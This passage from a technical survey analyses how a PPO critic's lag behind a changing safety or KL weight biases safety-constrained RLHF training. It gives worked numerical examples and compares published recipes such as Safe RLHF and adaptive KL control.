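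The last term is a baseline, so it drops out. The rest equals the signal that a perfect critic would give if the safety weight were $\lambda_{\text{eff}}$. The lag therefore biases the gradient by making training apply a safety weight that is $(1-g^N)/\kappa$ updates out of date. This delay is zero for the last token, where $N = 0$, and longest for the earliest tokens.

The same factor appears in Su and colleagues' bound on how much critic error can bias the policy. Without discounting, one coefficient in the bound equals $1 - g^{H-1}$ for a response of $H$ tokens, which is $1 - g^N$ for the first token. Their theorem assumes a fixed reward, so it doesn't cover a moving safety weight.

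By the same algebra, a cost that arrives during a response, $l$ tokens after the choice, has an effective weight of $g^l\lambda + (1-g^l)\tilde\lambda$. The lag therefore has little effect when a robot is penalized for torque as it uses it, but nearly its full effect when a language model's cost arrives hundreds of tokens after the choice.

### A worked example

Let λ be 1.5 and rising by Δ = 0.01 per update, with κ = 0.05 and $g = 0.95$. The lag is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, so the critic's predictions reflect a weight of 1.3. For a partial response with an expected cost of 3, the prediction is too high by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6.

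| Tokens still to come | Weight on the observed score | Effective safety weight | Delay in updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.50 | 0 |
| 10 | 60% | 1.42 | 8 |
| 30 | 21% | 1.34 | 16 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 1.30 | 20 |

In a 300-token response, 241 tokens have at least 95% of the full lag, so for most of the response, training behaves almost as if the safety weight were 1.3. If $g$ were raised to 0.99, the lag 100 tokens before the end would fall to 0.13, but the advantages would be noisier.

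Whether a lag of 0.2 changes which token training favours depends on how close the tokens' values are. Suppose one next token has an expected reward of 6 and cost of 3, and another has a reward of 3.3 and cost of 1. At the current weight of 1.5 their values are 1.5 and 1.8, so training should favour the less harmful token. With 10 tokens to come, the weight is in effect 1.42 and the values are 1.74 and 1.88, so training still favours that token. With 100 tokens to come, the weight is in effect 1.3 and the values are 2.1 and 2.0, so training favours the more harmful one. The two values are equal at a weight of 1.35, and the lag can reverse only choices whose break-even weight lies between 1.3 and 1.5. For other choices, it changes only how strongly training favours one token over the other.

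### Critics that learn from their own predictions

So far the critic has learned from final scores, but standard PPO often uses a different target. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) writes this target as the advantage estimate plus the critic's old prediction. When $g < 1$, the target contains old predictions, which reflect old safety weights.

The lag then depends on position. Let $\ell_N$ be the lag in the critic's prediction at a state with $N$ tokens to come after the next one, and let $m_N$ be the lag in that prediction's training target. The target mixes later predictions in the same proportions as the advantage does, so

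$$m_N = (1-g)\sum_{l=1}^{N} g^{\,l-1}\,\ell_{N-l}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad m_{N+1} = g\,m_N + (1-g)\,\ell_N.$$

In a steady state, each update must make up exactly what the weight's movement adds, which means $\kappa(\ell_N - m_N) = \Delta$. Substituting this into the second equation gives $m_{N+1} = m_N + (1-g)\Delta/\kappa$. Since $m_0 = 0$,

$$m_N = N(1-g)\,\frac{\Delta}{\kappa}.$$

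This is also the lag in the effective weight that reaches the policy. It now keeps growing with the number of tokens remaining, instead of leveling off at Δ/κ. In the worked example, the effective weight is 1.40 at 10 tokens from the end and 0.50 at 100 tokens. The average delay at 100 tokens is 100 updates, so the full lag appears only if λ moves in one direction for well over 100 updates, and a brief adjustment of λ causes a much smaller error.

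A developer can avoid this by using $g = 1$ for the critic's targets and a separate value of $g$ for the advantages. *VAPO* (2025), a training recipe for long reasoning, recommends computing the targets this way so that a reward at the end doesn't fade before it reaches the early tokens. The fading reward and the growing lag both occur because information about the final score must travel backwards through many predictions. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) reports that RLHF practitioners typically use a decay of 0.95 and start the critic from a trained reward model. In its tests of those defaults on long reasoning tasks, performance fell from the start of training and responses became much shorter.

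### How fast the critic should learn

A larger κ shortens the lag but makes the critic follow the luck of each batch more closely. If the noise in a prediction's target has variance $\sigma^2$ at each update, and is independent from one update to the next, the mean squared error of the prediction settles at

$$\frac{\kappa\,\sigma^2}{2-\kappa} + \left(\frac{\Delta\,V_C}{\kappa}\right)^2.$$

The first term comes from noise and the second from the lag. With the numbers from the worked example and σ = 2, the two errors are:

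| κ | Error from the lag | Typical error from noise | Combined (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.50 | 0.20 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The critic is most accurate when κ is about 0.1, but that κ isn't necessarily the best for the policy. The noise differs from batch to batch, so its effect averages out over many policy updates, while the lag pushes the policy in the same direction for as long as λ keeps rising. This favours a somewhat faster critic than the table suggests.

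κ is not a setting that a developer can type in. It depends on the learning rate, the number of passes over each batch and the shape of the loss. For example, four passes that each close 1.3% of the gap give a κ of about 0.05. A learning rate that decays to zero takes κ to zero with it, so the lag grows towards the end of training unless λ slows down at least as fast.

*T1* (2026) trains agents to work in a computer terminal and tracks the critic's explained variance, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than a constant. In trial runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, increasing the critic's learning rate from 10 to 20 times the policy's raised explained variance from −39 to 0.11. The final recipe uses a ratio of 15. The task has no safety weight, so a critic can fall badly behind even without one.

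The calculation so far assumes that λ moves steadily, but in practice it often oscillates. For a critic with κ = 0.05, the lag swings about 12% as much as λ when each cycle takes 1,000 updates, and 79% as much when it takes 100. In the faster case, the weight in the critic's predictions swings about 63% as far as λ and trails it by about 15 updates.

The lag can also help to cause the oscillation. As a rough model, suppose the policy responds immediately to the weight it is trained on, and that raising this weight by 1 lowers average cost by $c$. With an up-to-date critic and a small step size η for λ, λ approaches its solution smoothly. With a lagging critic and long responses, the policy responds to $\tilde\lambda$ instead, and near the solution

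$$\dot\lambda = -\eta c\,(\tilde\lambda - \lambda^*), \qquad \dot{\tilde\lambda} = \kappa\,(\lambda - \tilde\lambda),$$

where $\lambda^*$ is the weight at the solution. This pair of equations overshoots and oscillates whenever $\kappa < 4\eta c$. With η = 0.1 and $c$ = 0.5, any κ below 0.2 is slow enough. The oscillations die out in this model, but a real policy also takes time to respond, which adds a further delay.

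### What separate critics leave uncorrected

Separate critics don't have to move when λ does. If their predictions are $V_R + e_R$ and $V_C + e_C$, combining them with the current weight gives

$$V_R - \lambda V_C + (e_R - \lambda e_C).$$

Separate critics remove the lag in λ and, under the assumptions above, all the systematic error. Real policies change, however, so the critics still have to track them. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) justifies separate critics on the grounds that they avoid fast changes in scale when the multipliers move and only have to model the agent's changing behaviour.

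We can calculate the remaining error in the same way as the lag. If the policy's expected cost at some state changes by $D_C$ per update and its expected reward by $D_R$, the critics settle at errors of $e_C = -D_C/\kappa$ and $e_R = -D_R/\kappa$. For example, if expected cost falls by 0.01 per update and κ is 0.05, the cost critic overestimates cost by 0.2. This lowers the combined value estimate by 0.3 at λ = 1.5 and by 1 at λ = 5. The cost critic's error therefore has a larger effect when the safety weight is large, which is also when the constraint is hardest to meet.

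Dividing by $1 + \lambda$, as Stooke and colleagues do, keeps this error from growing without limit. But the division shrinks the correct signal by the same factor, so the error stays the same size relative to the signal.

*Finite-Time Analysis of Importance-Corrected Momentum Actor-Critic over a Markovian Trajectory* (2026) bounds the moving-policy error for a simpler kind of critic. The error from using a critic fitted to the previous policy is at most a constant times the distance the policy's parameters have moved since. Slower policy updates therefore reduce this error for separate critics, but slower updates of λ do so only indirectly.

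A mixed critic has to follow the policy as well. To a first approximation its total error is

$$\frac{\Delta V_C + \lambda D_C - D_R}{\kappa},$$

and separate critics remove only the first term. This doesn't always make the predictions more accurate. When λ rises, cost usually falls, so the first two terms have opposite signs wherever expected cost is positive. In the worked example, suppose expected cost falls by 0.02 per update while expected reward stays the same. The two terms are then 0.03 and −0.03, and the mixed critic happens to be right, while the separate critics' combined value is too low by 0.6. The cancellation is a coincidence that holds at some states and not others. It does mean that a comparison of overall prediction error could favour the mixed critic for a while, even though its view of the safety weight is out of date.

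A biased cost critic can do more harm if the algorithm also uses its predictions to update λ. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) calls bias "doubly important" in that case, because it affects both the policy's gradient and the weight on cost. If the critic underestimates cost, λ can settle while the policy is still exceeding the cost limit, and nothing in training corrects it. The researchers therefore updated λ using the actual costs from training episodes.

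### Published bounds on critics with drifting rewards

A mixed critic is a special case of a critic whose reward changes over time. Jali, Pathak and colleagues (2025) analysed the general case in *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL*. Leaving out noise and constants, the critic's error $e$ in their proof obeys

$$e_{k+1}^2 \;\lesssim\; (1-\alpha)\,e_k^2 + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,(\text{change in the true values})^2,$$

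where α is the critic's step size. This settles at an error equal to the change divided by α. With a change of $\Delta V_C = 0.03$ per update and α = 0.05 it gives 0.6, the same as the worked example. The two results agree on how the error depends on drift and learning speed. The proof doesn't confirm the exact figure, because its constants depend on the problem.

Their result limits the total amount by which rewards may change over the run. For a critic trained on the mixed reward, each change in the reward is at most $|\Delta\lambda|$ times the largest possible cost. If λ rises from 0 to 1.5 and stays there, the total change is at most 1.5 times that cost, however long the run lasts, and the average error from drift approaches zero. If λ oscillates forever, the total keeps growing and the average error may not approach zero.

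Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, bound the squared error of gradient descent on a moving target. Their bound has a noise term proportional to the step size and a drift term proportional to the squared ratio of drift to step size. The formula for choosing κ has the same two terms. In their analysis, the best step size and the smallest achievable squared error both grow with the drift to the power 2/3. So if λ moved eight times more slowly, the best achievable root-mean-square error would only halve.

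Jali and colleagues recommend a critic step size that grows as the average drift to the power 1/3. For small drifts, this makes the critic faster than one tuned for slow, steady drift. Their bound has to allow for uneven change because all the drift it permits could happen in a few sudden jumps, and a critic tuned for steady drift would recover from each jump too slowly. The same caution applies when a safety weight jumps after a bad batch.

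For constrained training, Panda and Bhatnagar's schedule suggests that a moving policy is a bigger problem than a moving weight λ. With their best step sizes, the ratio of λ's step to the critic's shrinks as $t^{-0.6}$, while the ratio of the policy's step to the critic's shrinks only as $t^{-0.2}$. Their bound on how far the critic's target moves when the policy changes is also proportional to the number of possible actions, while the corresponding bound for λ isn't. A language model's actions are the tokens in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000, so the bound for the policy is too loose to show how large the actual error is.

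All three analyses need assumptions that a large network doesn't meet. Jali and colleagues' main analysis uses a separate value for every state and action, Panda and Bhatnagar use fixed linear features, and Cutler and colleagues require a loss with a single, strongly curved minimum. In each case, these assumptions guarantee that the critic steadily approaches the right answer.

### Where large networks depart from the calculation

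The assumption that the critic can represent the correct values looks the weakest. Li and colleagues studied PPO critics in language models trained on mathematics problems. They estimated the true value of a partial response by having the model finish it many times and averaging the scores. The true values often rose or fell sharply within a response, while the critic's predictions barely changed.

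Part of the cause lies in the loss. With $g = 1$ and a single score $S$ at the end, every position in a response has the same target, and the average squared error of the predictions $v_t$ splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t - S)^2 = (\bar v - S)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t - \bar v)^2,$$

where $\bar v$ is the average prediction for the response. The second part penalises any variation within the response. Over many responses a perfect critic would still learn the right variation, because it would reduce the first part by more. In practice the penalty pushes towards flatness from the start. Training the critic on only three well-separated positions per response reduced its error by 36%, 11% and 21% at 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through.

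*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how often a critic correctly predicts whether value rises or falls between two points in a response, judged against an estimate of the true change. The critic was right 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, when guessing would give 50%. The changing policy does not fully explain these results, because with the policy frozen, a standard critic was right only 50.5% of the time and a redesigned one 52.7%. *Hista and Numca* (2026) likewise found that a PPO critic's estimates collapsed to roughly the average score of the responses to the same prompt, with a decay of either 0.95 or 1.

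Flat predictions change what the lag does. Suppose the critic's later predictions reproduce only a fraction $f$ of the true difference between two possible next tokens. The effective safety weight becomes

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \frac{g^N\lambda + (1-g^N)\,f\,\tilde\lambda}{g^N + (1-g^N)\,f}.$$

With $f = 0.2$ and the numbers from the worked example, the effective weight at 10 tokens from the end is 1.48, closer to the correct 1.5 than before, but at 100 tokens it is 1.31, hardly any better. A completely flat critic would give the right weight, because only the observed score would distinguish between tokens. But at 100 tokens from the end that score's weight is only 0.6%, so the policy would learn almost nothing about those tokens.

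Separate critics can also distort the effective safety weight, regardless of how fast λ moves. If the reward critic captures a fraction $f_R$ of the differences between tokens and the cost critic captures a fraction $f_C$, the effective weight far from the end is close to $\lambda f_C/f_R$. With $f_R = 0.5$ and $f_C = 0.25$, a safety weight of 1.5 acts like one of 0.76 at 100 tokens from the end. This error of 0.74 is much larger than the lag of 0.2 in the worked example, and it persists after λ has settled. How often it occurs is an open question, because Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues measured critics for correct answers, not harm.

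The assumption that κ is uniform probably fails too. Li and colleagues found that neighbouring tokens push the critic's parameters in similar directions, which suggests that a critic learns the overall level of a response's value faster than the differences between its tokens. If κ were 0.2 for the level and 0.01 for the differences, a weight rising by 0.01 per update would produce a lag of 0.05 in the level and 1.0 in the differences. The critic's loss would mostly reflect the smaller lag, because the level accounts for most of that loss, but the larger lag would bias the policy.

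Value clipping makes κ depend on how far λ moves. The *T1* recipe clips the critic's loss so that moving a prediction more than 0.2 from its old value doesn't reduce the loss any further. For a partial response with an expected cost of 3, the correct prediction moves by 3Δ per update. If the clip acted as a strict cap, the critic would fall further and further behind once λ moved by more than about 0.067 per update, and there would be no steady lag to calculate. *T1* and *VAPO* both train the critic before the policy starts to change, which removes the critic's initial error but can't prevent a lag that builds up again each time λ moves.

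## What published language model recipes do

A value head's estimates lag behind changes in the safety weight only if it learns a single score that mixes reward and safety. Safe RLHF's safety weight can change quickly, but the method avoids this lag by using separate critics for the two. The best-documented case of a single value head learning a changing mixture comes from early RLHF systems, some of which adjusted the weight of the KL penalty during training.

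### Safe RLHF's algorithm

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions, and ran three rounds of Safe RLHF. In each round, they collected new human rankings, fitted new reward and cost models, and trained the policy with PPO. The reference model was the policy from the start of the round, so the KL penalty limited drift within a round but not across all three.

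Write $k_t = \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the log ratio at token $t$, and let $R_t$ and $C_t$ be the scores from the reward and cost models, which are zero before the last token. Safe RLHF puts half of the KL penalty into each signal:

$$\hat r_t = R_t - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,k_t, \qquad \hat c_t = C_t + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,k_t.$$

GAE then produces one set of advantages for $\hat r$ and another for $\hat c$. Training combines the two signals with weights 1 and −λ and divides by 1 + λ. The policy therefore responds to a per-token score of

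$$\frac{\hat r_t - \lambda \hat c_t}{1+\lambda} = \frac{R_t - \lambda C_t}{1+\lambda} - \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,k_t = \frac{R_t - \lambda C_t}{1+\lambda} - \frac{\beta}{2}\,k_t.$$

Dai and colleagues split the KL penalty equally between the reward and the cost, so its strength is β/2 whatever λ is. They set β to 0.1, which makes the strength 0.05. If they had put the whole penalty into the reward, dividing by 1 + λ would have weakened it to β/(1 + λ), or 0.02 at λ = 4. The split also keeps λ out of the values both critics learn to predict.

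It does change the problem being solved, though. Multiplying the combined score by 1 + λ gives $R - \lambda C - \tfrac{\beta}{2}(1+\lambda)k$, so drifting from the reference model becomes more expensive relative to reward as λ rises. With a fixed KL price, a higher λ never raises the expected cost of the best policy. Here it can. Differentiating the expected cost of the best policy for each λ gives, for a single prompt,

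$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[C]}{d\lambda} = -\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(C) + \operatorname{Cov}(R,C)}{\tfrac{\beta}{2}(1+\lambda)^2}.$$

Cost falls as λ rises unless helpful responses are so consistently harmless that the covariance of reward and cost outweighs the variance of cost. For example, if one response has reward 4 and cost −1 and another has reward 0 and cost 1, the first leads by 4 points at λ = 0, by 3 at λ = 1 and by 2 when λ is very large. In the ordinary Lagrangian, its lead would grow from 4 to 6 between λ = 0 and λ = 1. A lead of 2 is overwhelming when the KL strength is 0.05, so the effect matters only for responses with much closer scores.

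Dai and colleagues' equations apply PPO's clipping to the reward and cost objectives separately, then subtract the cost objective from the reward objective. For reward, PPO maximises the smaller of a clipped and an unclipped term. Training minimises cost, so the equivalent rule would use the larger term, but the printed equation uses the smaller one.

Suppose a token has a cost advantage of 1 and the clip range is 0.1, as in Safe RLHF. If the token's probability has fallen to 0.8 times the original, the unclipped term is 0.8 and the clipped term is 0.9. Training uses the smaller, unclipped term, so it keeps pushing the probability down when the clip should have stopped it. If the probability has instead risen to 1.2 times the original, the terms are 1.2 and 1.1. The smaller term is now the clipped one, which is constant, so training does nothing to bring the probability back down.

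Combining the advantages first and clipping once avoids this problem. The two versions give the same gradient on the first update after sampling, when every ratio is 1, and differ only once some ratios leave the clip range. Anyone reproducing Safe RLHF should therefore check which version the released code uses. They should also check the GAE decay, which the paper doesn't give, because it affects how critic errors change the policy.

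The policy update also includes a supervised loss on Alpaca's instruction data, with a coefficient of 8 in the first round, 2 in the second and 1 in the third. Dai and colleagues don't divide this loss by 1 + λ, so it too gains weight relative to the reward when λ rises.

### How fast Safe RLHF's safety weight moves

Safe RLHF updates the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ positive. If $v_k$ is the average cost minus the threshold, the update is

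$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,v_k.$$

Dai and colleagues estimate the average cost with a moving average of the cost model's outputs, not with the cost critic. The moving average smooths out noise between batches, but it lags behind the current policy because it still includes costs from older versions.

The factor $\lambda_k$ in the update makes the speed of λ depend strongly on its current value. For small steps, λ changes by about $\alpha\lambda^2 v$ per update, which means that $1/\lambda$ falls by $\alpha v$ per update. Doubling λ therefore takes about

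$$\frac{1}{2\,\alpha\,\lambda\,v}$$

updates. With α = 0.04, λ = 1 and a steady violation of 1, that is 12.5 updates. The next doubling takes half as long, and the one after that half as long again.

| Round | Policy and critic schedules | Cost threshold | Starting λ | α | Updates to double λ at a violation of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cosine | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 50 |
| 2 | Constant | −3 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 25 |
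| 3 | Constant | −3 | 1 | 0.04 | 12.5 |

The lower threshold in rounds two and three can make λ grow even faster. A policy with an average cost of 0 meets the limit in round one but exceeds it by 3 in round three, where λ would double in about four updates.

If the average cost stayed 1 above the threshold, the exact update with α = 0.04 would take λ from 1 to about 2 in 13 updates, to 4.4 in 20 and to more than 170 in 27. The rule becomes erratic when λ is this large. If the average cost then fell to 1 below the threshold, one update would cut λ from 176 to about 0.15. A real policy should reduce its cost long before λ gets that large, and a ceiling on λ would prevent the problem, but the paper doesn't mention one.

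λ changes slowly when it is small. If a long run of harmless responses has brought it down to 0.1 and costs then rise to 1 above the threshold, λ needs about 225 updates to get back to 1. This fits poorly with the stated aim that any change in harm should be "rapidly reflected in the multiplier". In the convergence theorems, by contrast, the multiplier is meant to change slowly, and the OmniSafe documentation also describes a "slow update of the penalty factor".

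In round three, λ rises by 0.04 per update when λ = 1 and the violation is 1. If λ had kept rising at that rate, we estimate that a mixed critic with κ = 0.05 would have settled 0.8 behind it.

In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to models that read images as well as text, and found training "highly unstable". When progress stalled, they often couldn't tell whether the cause was the preference data, the training settings or constrained optimisation itself. They added what they call a budget bound to make training steadier.

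According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence safety guarantee, and SafeDPO (2025) handles the constrained problem through supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning.

### Why the learning rates don't settle the question

In all three rounds, Dai and colleagues used a learning rate of $9.65 \times 10^{-6}$ for the policy and about half that, $5 \times 10^{-6}$, for the critics. Tessler and colleagues used the same ratio in their robot experiments. In the theorems, the critics usually learn faster than the policy. The learning rate for λ was about 1,000 times the policy's in round one and 4,000 times in the other two.

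These ratios alone don't establish a violation of the speed ordering, because a learning rate multiplies a gradient, and the gradients for λ and for a network's parameters have different units and sizes. A network also has billions of parameters that can move together, whereas λ is one number.

Suppose the last layer of a value head sums 4,096 inputs, each close to 1, and the optimiser moves every weight by $5 \times 10^{-6}$ in the same direction. This is roughly the most that a common optimiser such as Adam would move them in one typical step. The prediction then changes by 4,096 × 5 × 10⁻⁶, or about 0.02, before counting changes in earlier layers. In round three, λ moves by 0.04 when λ = 1 and the violation is 1. This is about twice the change in the prediction, although the learning rate for λ is 8,000 times larger.

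To compare speeds properly, a developer would measure how long each component takes to respond:

- **Critic:** Freeze the policy and count the updates until the critic's systematic error halves. For a mixed critic, change λ by a known amount first.
- **Policy:** Change λ by a fixed amount, hold it there, and count the updates until average cost has moved halfway to its new level.
- **Safety weight:** Record how far λ moves during those two periods in a normal run.

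The theory is a good approximation if λ barely changes while the critic and policy adjust. Dai and colleagues plot λ and the moving average of cost for the first round, which helps with the last measurement, but they don't report the first two.

The learning-rate schedules are easier to judge. The constant rates in rounds two and three support, at best, convergence to a neighbourhood of the solution. In round one, the policy's and critics' rates follow a cosine schedule, which usually brings them close to zero by the end. The paper lists one value of α for that round and no schedule for it. If α stayed constant, λ's updates became faster relative to the policy's as training went on, whereas the theorems require them to become slower.

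### Adaptive KL control

The moving mixture in early RLHF came from a practical problem. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on reward minus β times the log ratio to the original model. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes drifted by quite different amounts, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, the researchers therefore chose a target for the KL divergence and let β adjust:

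$$e_t = \operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{\text{KL}_t - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + K e_t).$$

β rises when the model has drifted too far and falls when it has drifted less than the target, much like a safety weight with drift as the cost. With $K = 0.1$, it can change by at most 2% per update, so doubling takes at least 35 updates. Safe RLHF's λ moves by about 4% in round three at λ = 1 and a violation of 1, and by more when either is larger.

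According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the value head in many RLHF systems learns to predict the "KL-shaped return", meaning the score with the KL penalty included. When the penalty's weight, β, changes, the correct prediction changes too, and the value head's estimates lag behind it, as happens with any critic that predicts reward and penalty together.

Because β changes by a percentage, the lag is easiest to state as a ratio. If β rises by a fraction $\rho$ per update, the older coefficient $\tilde\beta$ in the critic's predictions settles at

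$$\frac{\tilde\beta}{\beta} = \frac{\kappa}{\kappa + \rho}.$$

With κ = 0.05, the critic's predictions use a coefficient that is 29% too low when the true coefficient rises steadily at the maximum 2% per update, and 67% too high when it falls steadily at 2%. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) used the same controller but generally set $K$ to 0.2, which doubles the maximum rate of change. At a steady rise of 4% per update, the coefficient in the critic's predictions would be 44% too low.

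The lag is largest when β keeps moving in one direction for many updates, and less of it reaches the policy than these percentages suggest. The KL penalty applies at every token, so much of the penalty that follows a choice comes soon after it and enters the advantage directly at the current β. In the style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, the model wrote only 24 tokens. If the GAE decay were 0.95, 31% of even the last token's penalty would enter the first token's advantage directly at the current β.

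*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) compared PPO with and without an adaptive KL controller. Without the controller, the model reached a high reward but drifted much further from the original model. With the controller, reward began to drop partway through training. The paper attributes this drop to the model having drifted so far that the KL term came to dominate the reward. A lagging value head would make such drift worse, because it understates the penalty while β is rising. But the comparison changed the controller and not the value head, so it can't show whether the value head contributed or the controller reacted too late.

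*Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) still used adaptive KL control, with β starting between 0.2 and 0.4, to train on a reward that combined the scores of several style classifiers. The researchers discarded runs that ended with a KL divergence above 20.

According to *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), most recent implementations had moved away from the adaptive controller. The paper's experiments used a fixed β of 0.05, or 0.0325 with larger reward models. A fixed coefficient removes this source of lag, but the developer has to choose the value by hand and gives up direct control over how far the model drifts.

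### Constrained RLHF with several rewards

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used moving weights to keep reward scores from rising too high. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations using two automatic scores, one for overlap with a human reply and one for matching its intent. Past a certain point, raising either score made the text worse on other measures, so they set a target for each score and used Lagrange multipliers to bring the model to those targets.

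The paper describes the mixed value as "non-stationary", since the same policy has a different value whenever the weights change. This could suggest a mixed critic, but the published algorithm has one value function per reward. It computes advantages separately and mixes them afterwards:

$$\hat A = \Bigl(N - \sum_{i=1}^N \sigma(\mu_i)\Bigr)\hat A_0 + \sum_{i=1}^N \sigma(\mu_i)\,\hat A_i.$$

Here $N$ is the number of constraints and $\sigma(\mu_i)$ is the weight on constraint $i$, which a sigmoid keeps between 0 and 1. In the two methods that performed best, $\hat A_0$ comes from the KL penalty, which has its own value function, so this design also removes the lag caused by adaptive KL control.

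Separate value functions matter here because the weights change often. In each round, the algorithm samples 1,280 items, divides them into batches of 64 and passes over them five times. It updates the multipliers after every batch, which makes 100 updates per round and 10,000 over the run. For each new batch, it combines the stored advantages using the latest weights. With a mixed critic, it would have to recompute the critic's predictions to do this.

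The value functions and the policy share a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ because a single optimiser step updates both. The paper's list of settings doesn't include a rate for the multipliers, so how fast they change relative to the policy and value functions is unknown. All 100 updates in a round use the same sampled responses. If those responses miss a target, the weight keeps moving in the same direction throughout the round, even if the policy has improved.

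The published algorithm originally used the value functions' predictions to judge whether a constraint was met. Moskovitz and colleagues found that these predictions were inaccurate early in training, which led to wrong weights and slower learning. They replaced the predictions with the rewards that the sampled responses earned. This change protects the multipliers from critic error, as the moving average of costs does in Safe RLHF.

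Even with separate value functions, the multipliers did not always settle. In an example run of one method, both the multipliers and the scores swung widely throughout training. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to the training procedure, which in simple settings guarantees convergence only for the average over the run. Lag in a mixed critic can't explain the swings, because the method has no mixed critic.

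They also found that momentum in the multiplier's optimiser kept the weights high for too long after a constraint was met. The function that bounds the weights also makes them slow to change near their limits. For constraints that require hitting a target exactly, the weight is $\tanh \xi$, which lies between −1 and 1. A gradient step on ξ changes this weight by an amount proportional to $(1 - \tanh^2 \xi)^2$. This factor is 1 when the weight is 0 and about 0.0095 when the weight is 0.95, so the weight moves roughly 100 times more slowly at 0.95 than at 0.

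*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports this slowness in its reimplementation of the method. The researchers replaced the tanh function with a cut-off at −1 and 1, so the weight could react at full speed until it reached a limit. Like Dai and colleagues, they treated a slow multiplier as a problem to fix, although convergence proofs usually depend on one.

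### Letting the safety weight move first

Liu and colleagues go furthest in this direction, taking several steps on the weight before each policy step to try to find the worst-case weight for the current policy. They prove that their algorithm converges to a point where the policy's gradient is close to zero, at a rate of $1/\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ policy steps. So not every convergence result requires the weight to change slowly.

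This theorem requires the objective to be strongly concave in the weight, meaning that it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount. The ordinary Lagrangian does not meet this condition because it is a straight line in λ. If cost is above the threshold, the worst-case weight is the highest one allowed, and if cost is below, it is zero.

One remedy is to subtract a small quadratic term, $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\lambda^2$. For a violation $v$ above zero, the worst-case weight is then $v/\mu$, up to the ceiling. The weight depends on the current violation rather than the sum of past ones, which should reduce overshoot. But it can stay above zero only if the violation does. If keeping the policy near the threshold requires a weight of 1.5 and $\mu$ is 0.1, training settles with an average cost 0.15 above the threshold.

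The theorem also assumes gradients estimated from sampled trajectories, without a learned critic. If Liu and colleagues' language model experiment used a mixed critic, as standard PPO would, it combined the fastest-changing weight with the critic design most sensitive to such changes. With κ = 0.05, if the weight jumped by 5 between two PPO updates and then stayed constant, the critic's predictions would still be 3.0 behind after ten more updates.

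*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* gives each constraint its own multiplier and sums all the weighted scores into a single reward. A value head trained on that reward would lag behind changes in all the multipliers, and the resulting errors would add together. They might partly cancel or reinforce one another, depending on which weights are rising and what each partial response is expected to score.

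### The recipes compared

The table lists the recipes in which a weight changes during training. The entries for Ziegler and colleagues and for Liu and colleagues assume a standard PPO value head.

| Recipe | Year | What the value head predicts | Policy and critic steps | Weight step | Conditions from the theorems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 2019 | Reward minus β times KL, with β moving | Policy: $1.41\times10^{-5}$ for style, $7.07\times10^{-6}$ for summaries | At most 2% per update | Limited weight speed, but $K$ doesn't shrink and the critic's target moves with β |
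| Dai and colleagues | 2023 | Reward and cost separately, each with half the KL penalty | Policy: $9.65\times10^{-6}$; critics: $5\times10^{-6}$ | 0.01, then 0.04, on ln λ | Critic targets don't depend on λ; constant rates in rounds two and three; λ meant to react quickly |
| Moskovitz and colleagues | 2023 | Each reward separately, with KL as its own reward in the best methods | $10^{-6}$ for both | 100 updates per round of sampling; rate not listed | Critic targets don't depend on the weights; weights bounded; no evidence that they move slowest |
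| Liu and colleagues | 2026 | Reward minus weighted cost | One PPO update per ten weight updates | 0.5 | Weight bounded but moves first; the matching theorem needs strong concavity and has no critic |

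## Experiments on critic design in simulated control tasks

Most of the design choices in the language model recipes appeared earlier in work on simulated robots and video games. The main experiments in that work, from 2020 to 2023, provide good evidence about how to adjust the safety weight. They provide much less evidence about critic design, because none of them varies it while keeping everything else fixed.

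### Damping the safety weight

The standard update for λ adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. Industrial controllers often add a term proportional to the current error and another for how fast the error is changing. The combination is PID control, and Stooke and colleagues applied it to λ. If $J_k$ is the average cost in iteration $k$ and $v_k = J_k - d$ is the violation, then

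$$\lambda_k = \max\bigl(0,\; K_P v_k + K_I I_k + K_D \max(0, J_k - J_{k-1})\bigr), \qquad I_k = \max(0,\, I_{k-1} + v_k).$$

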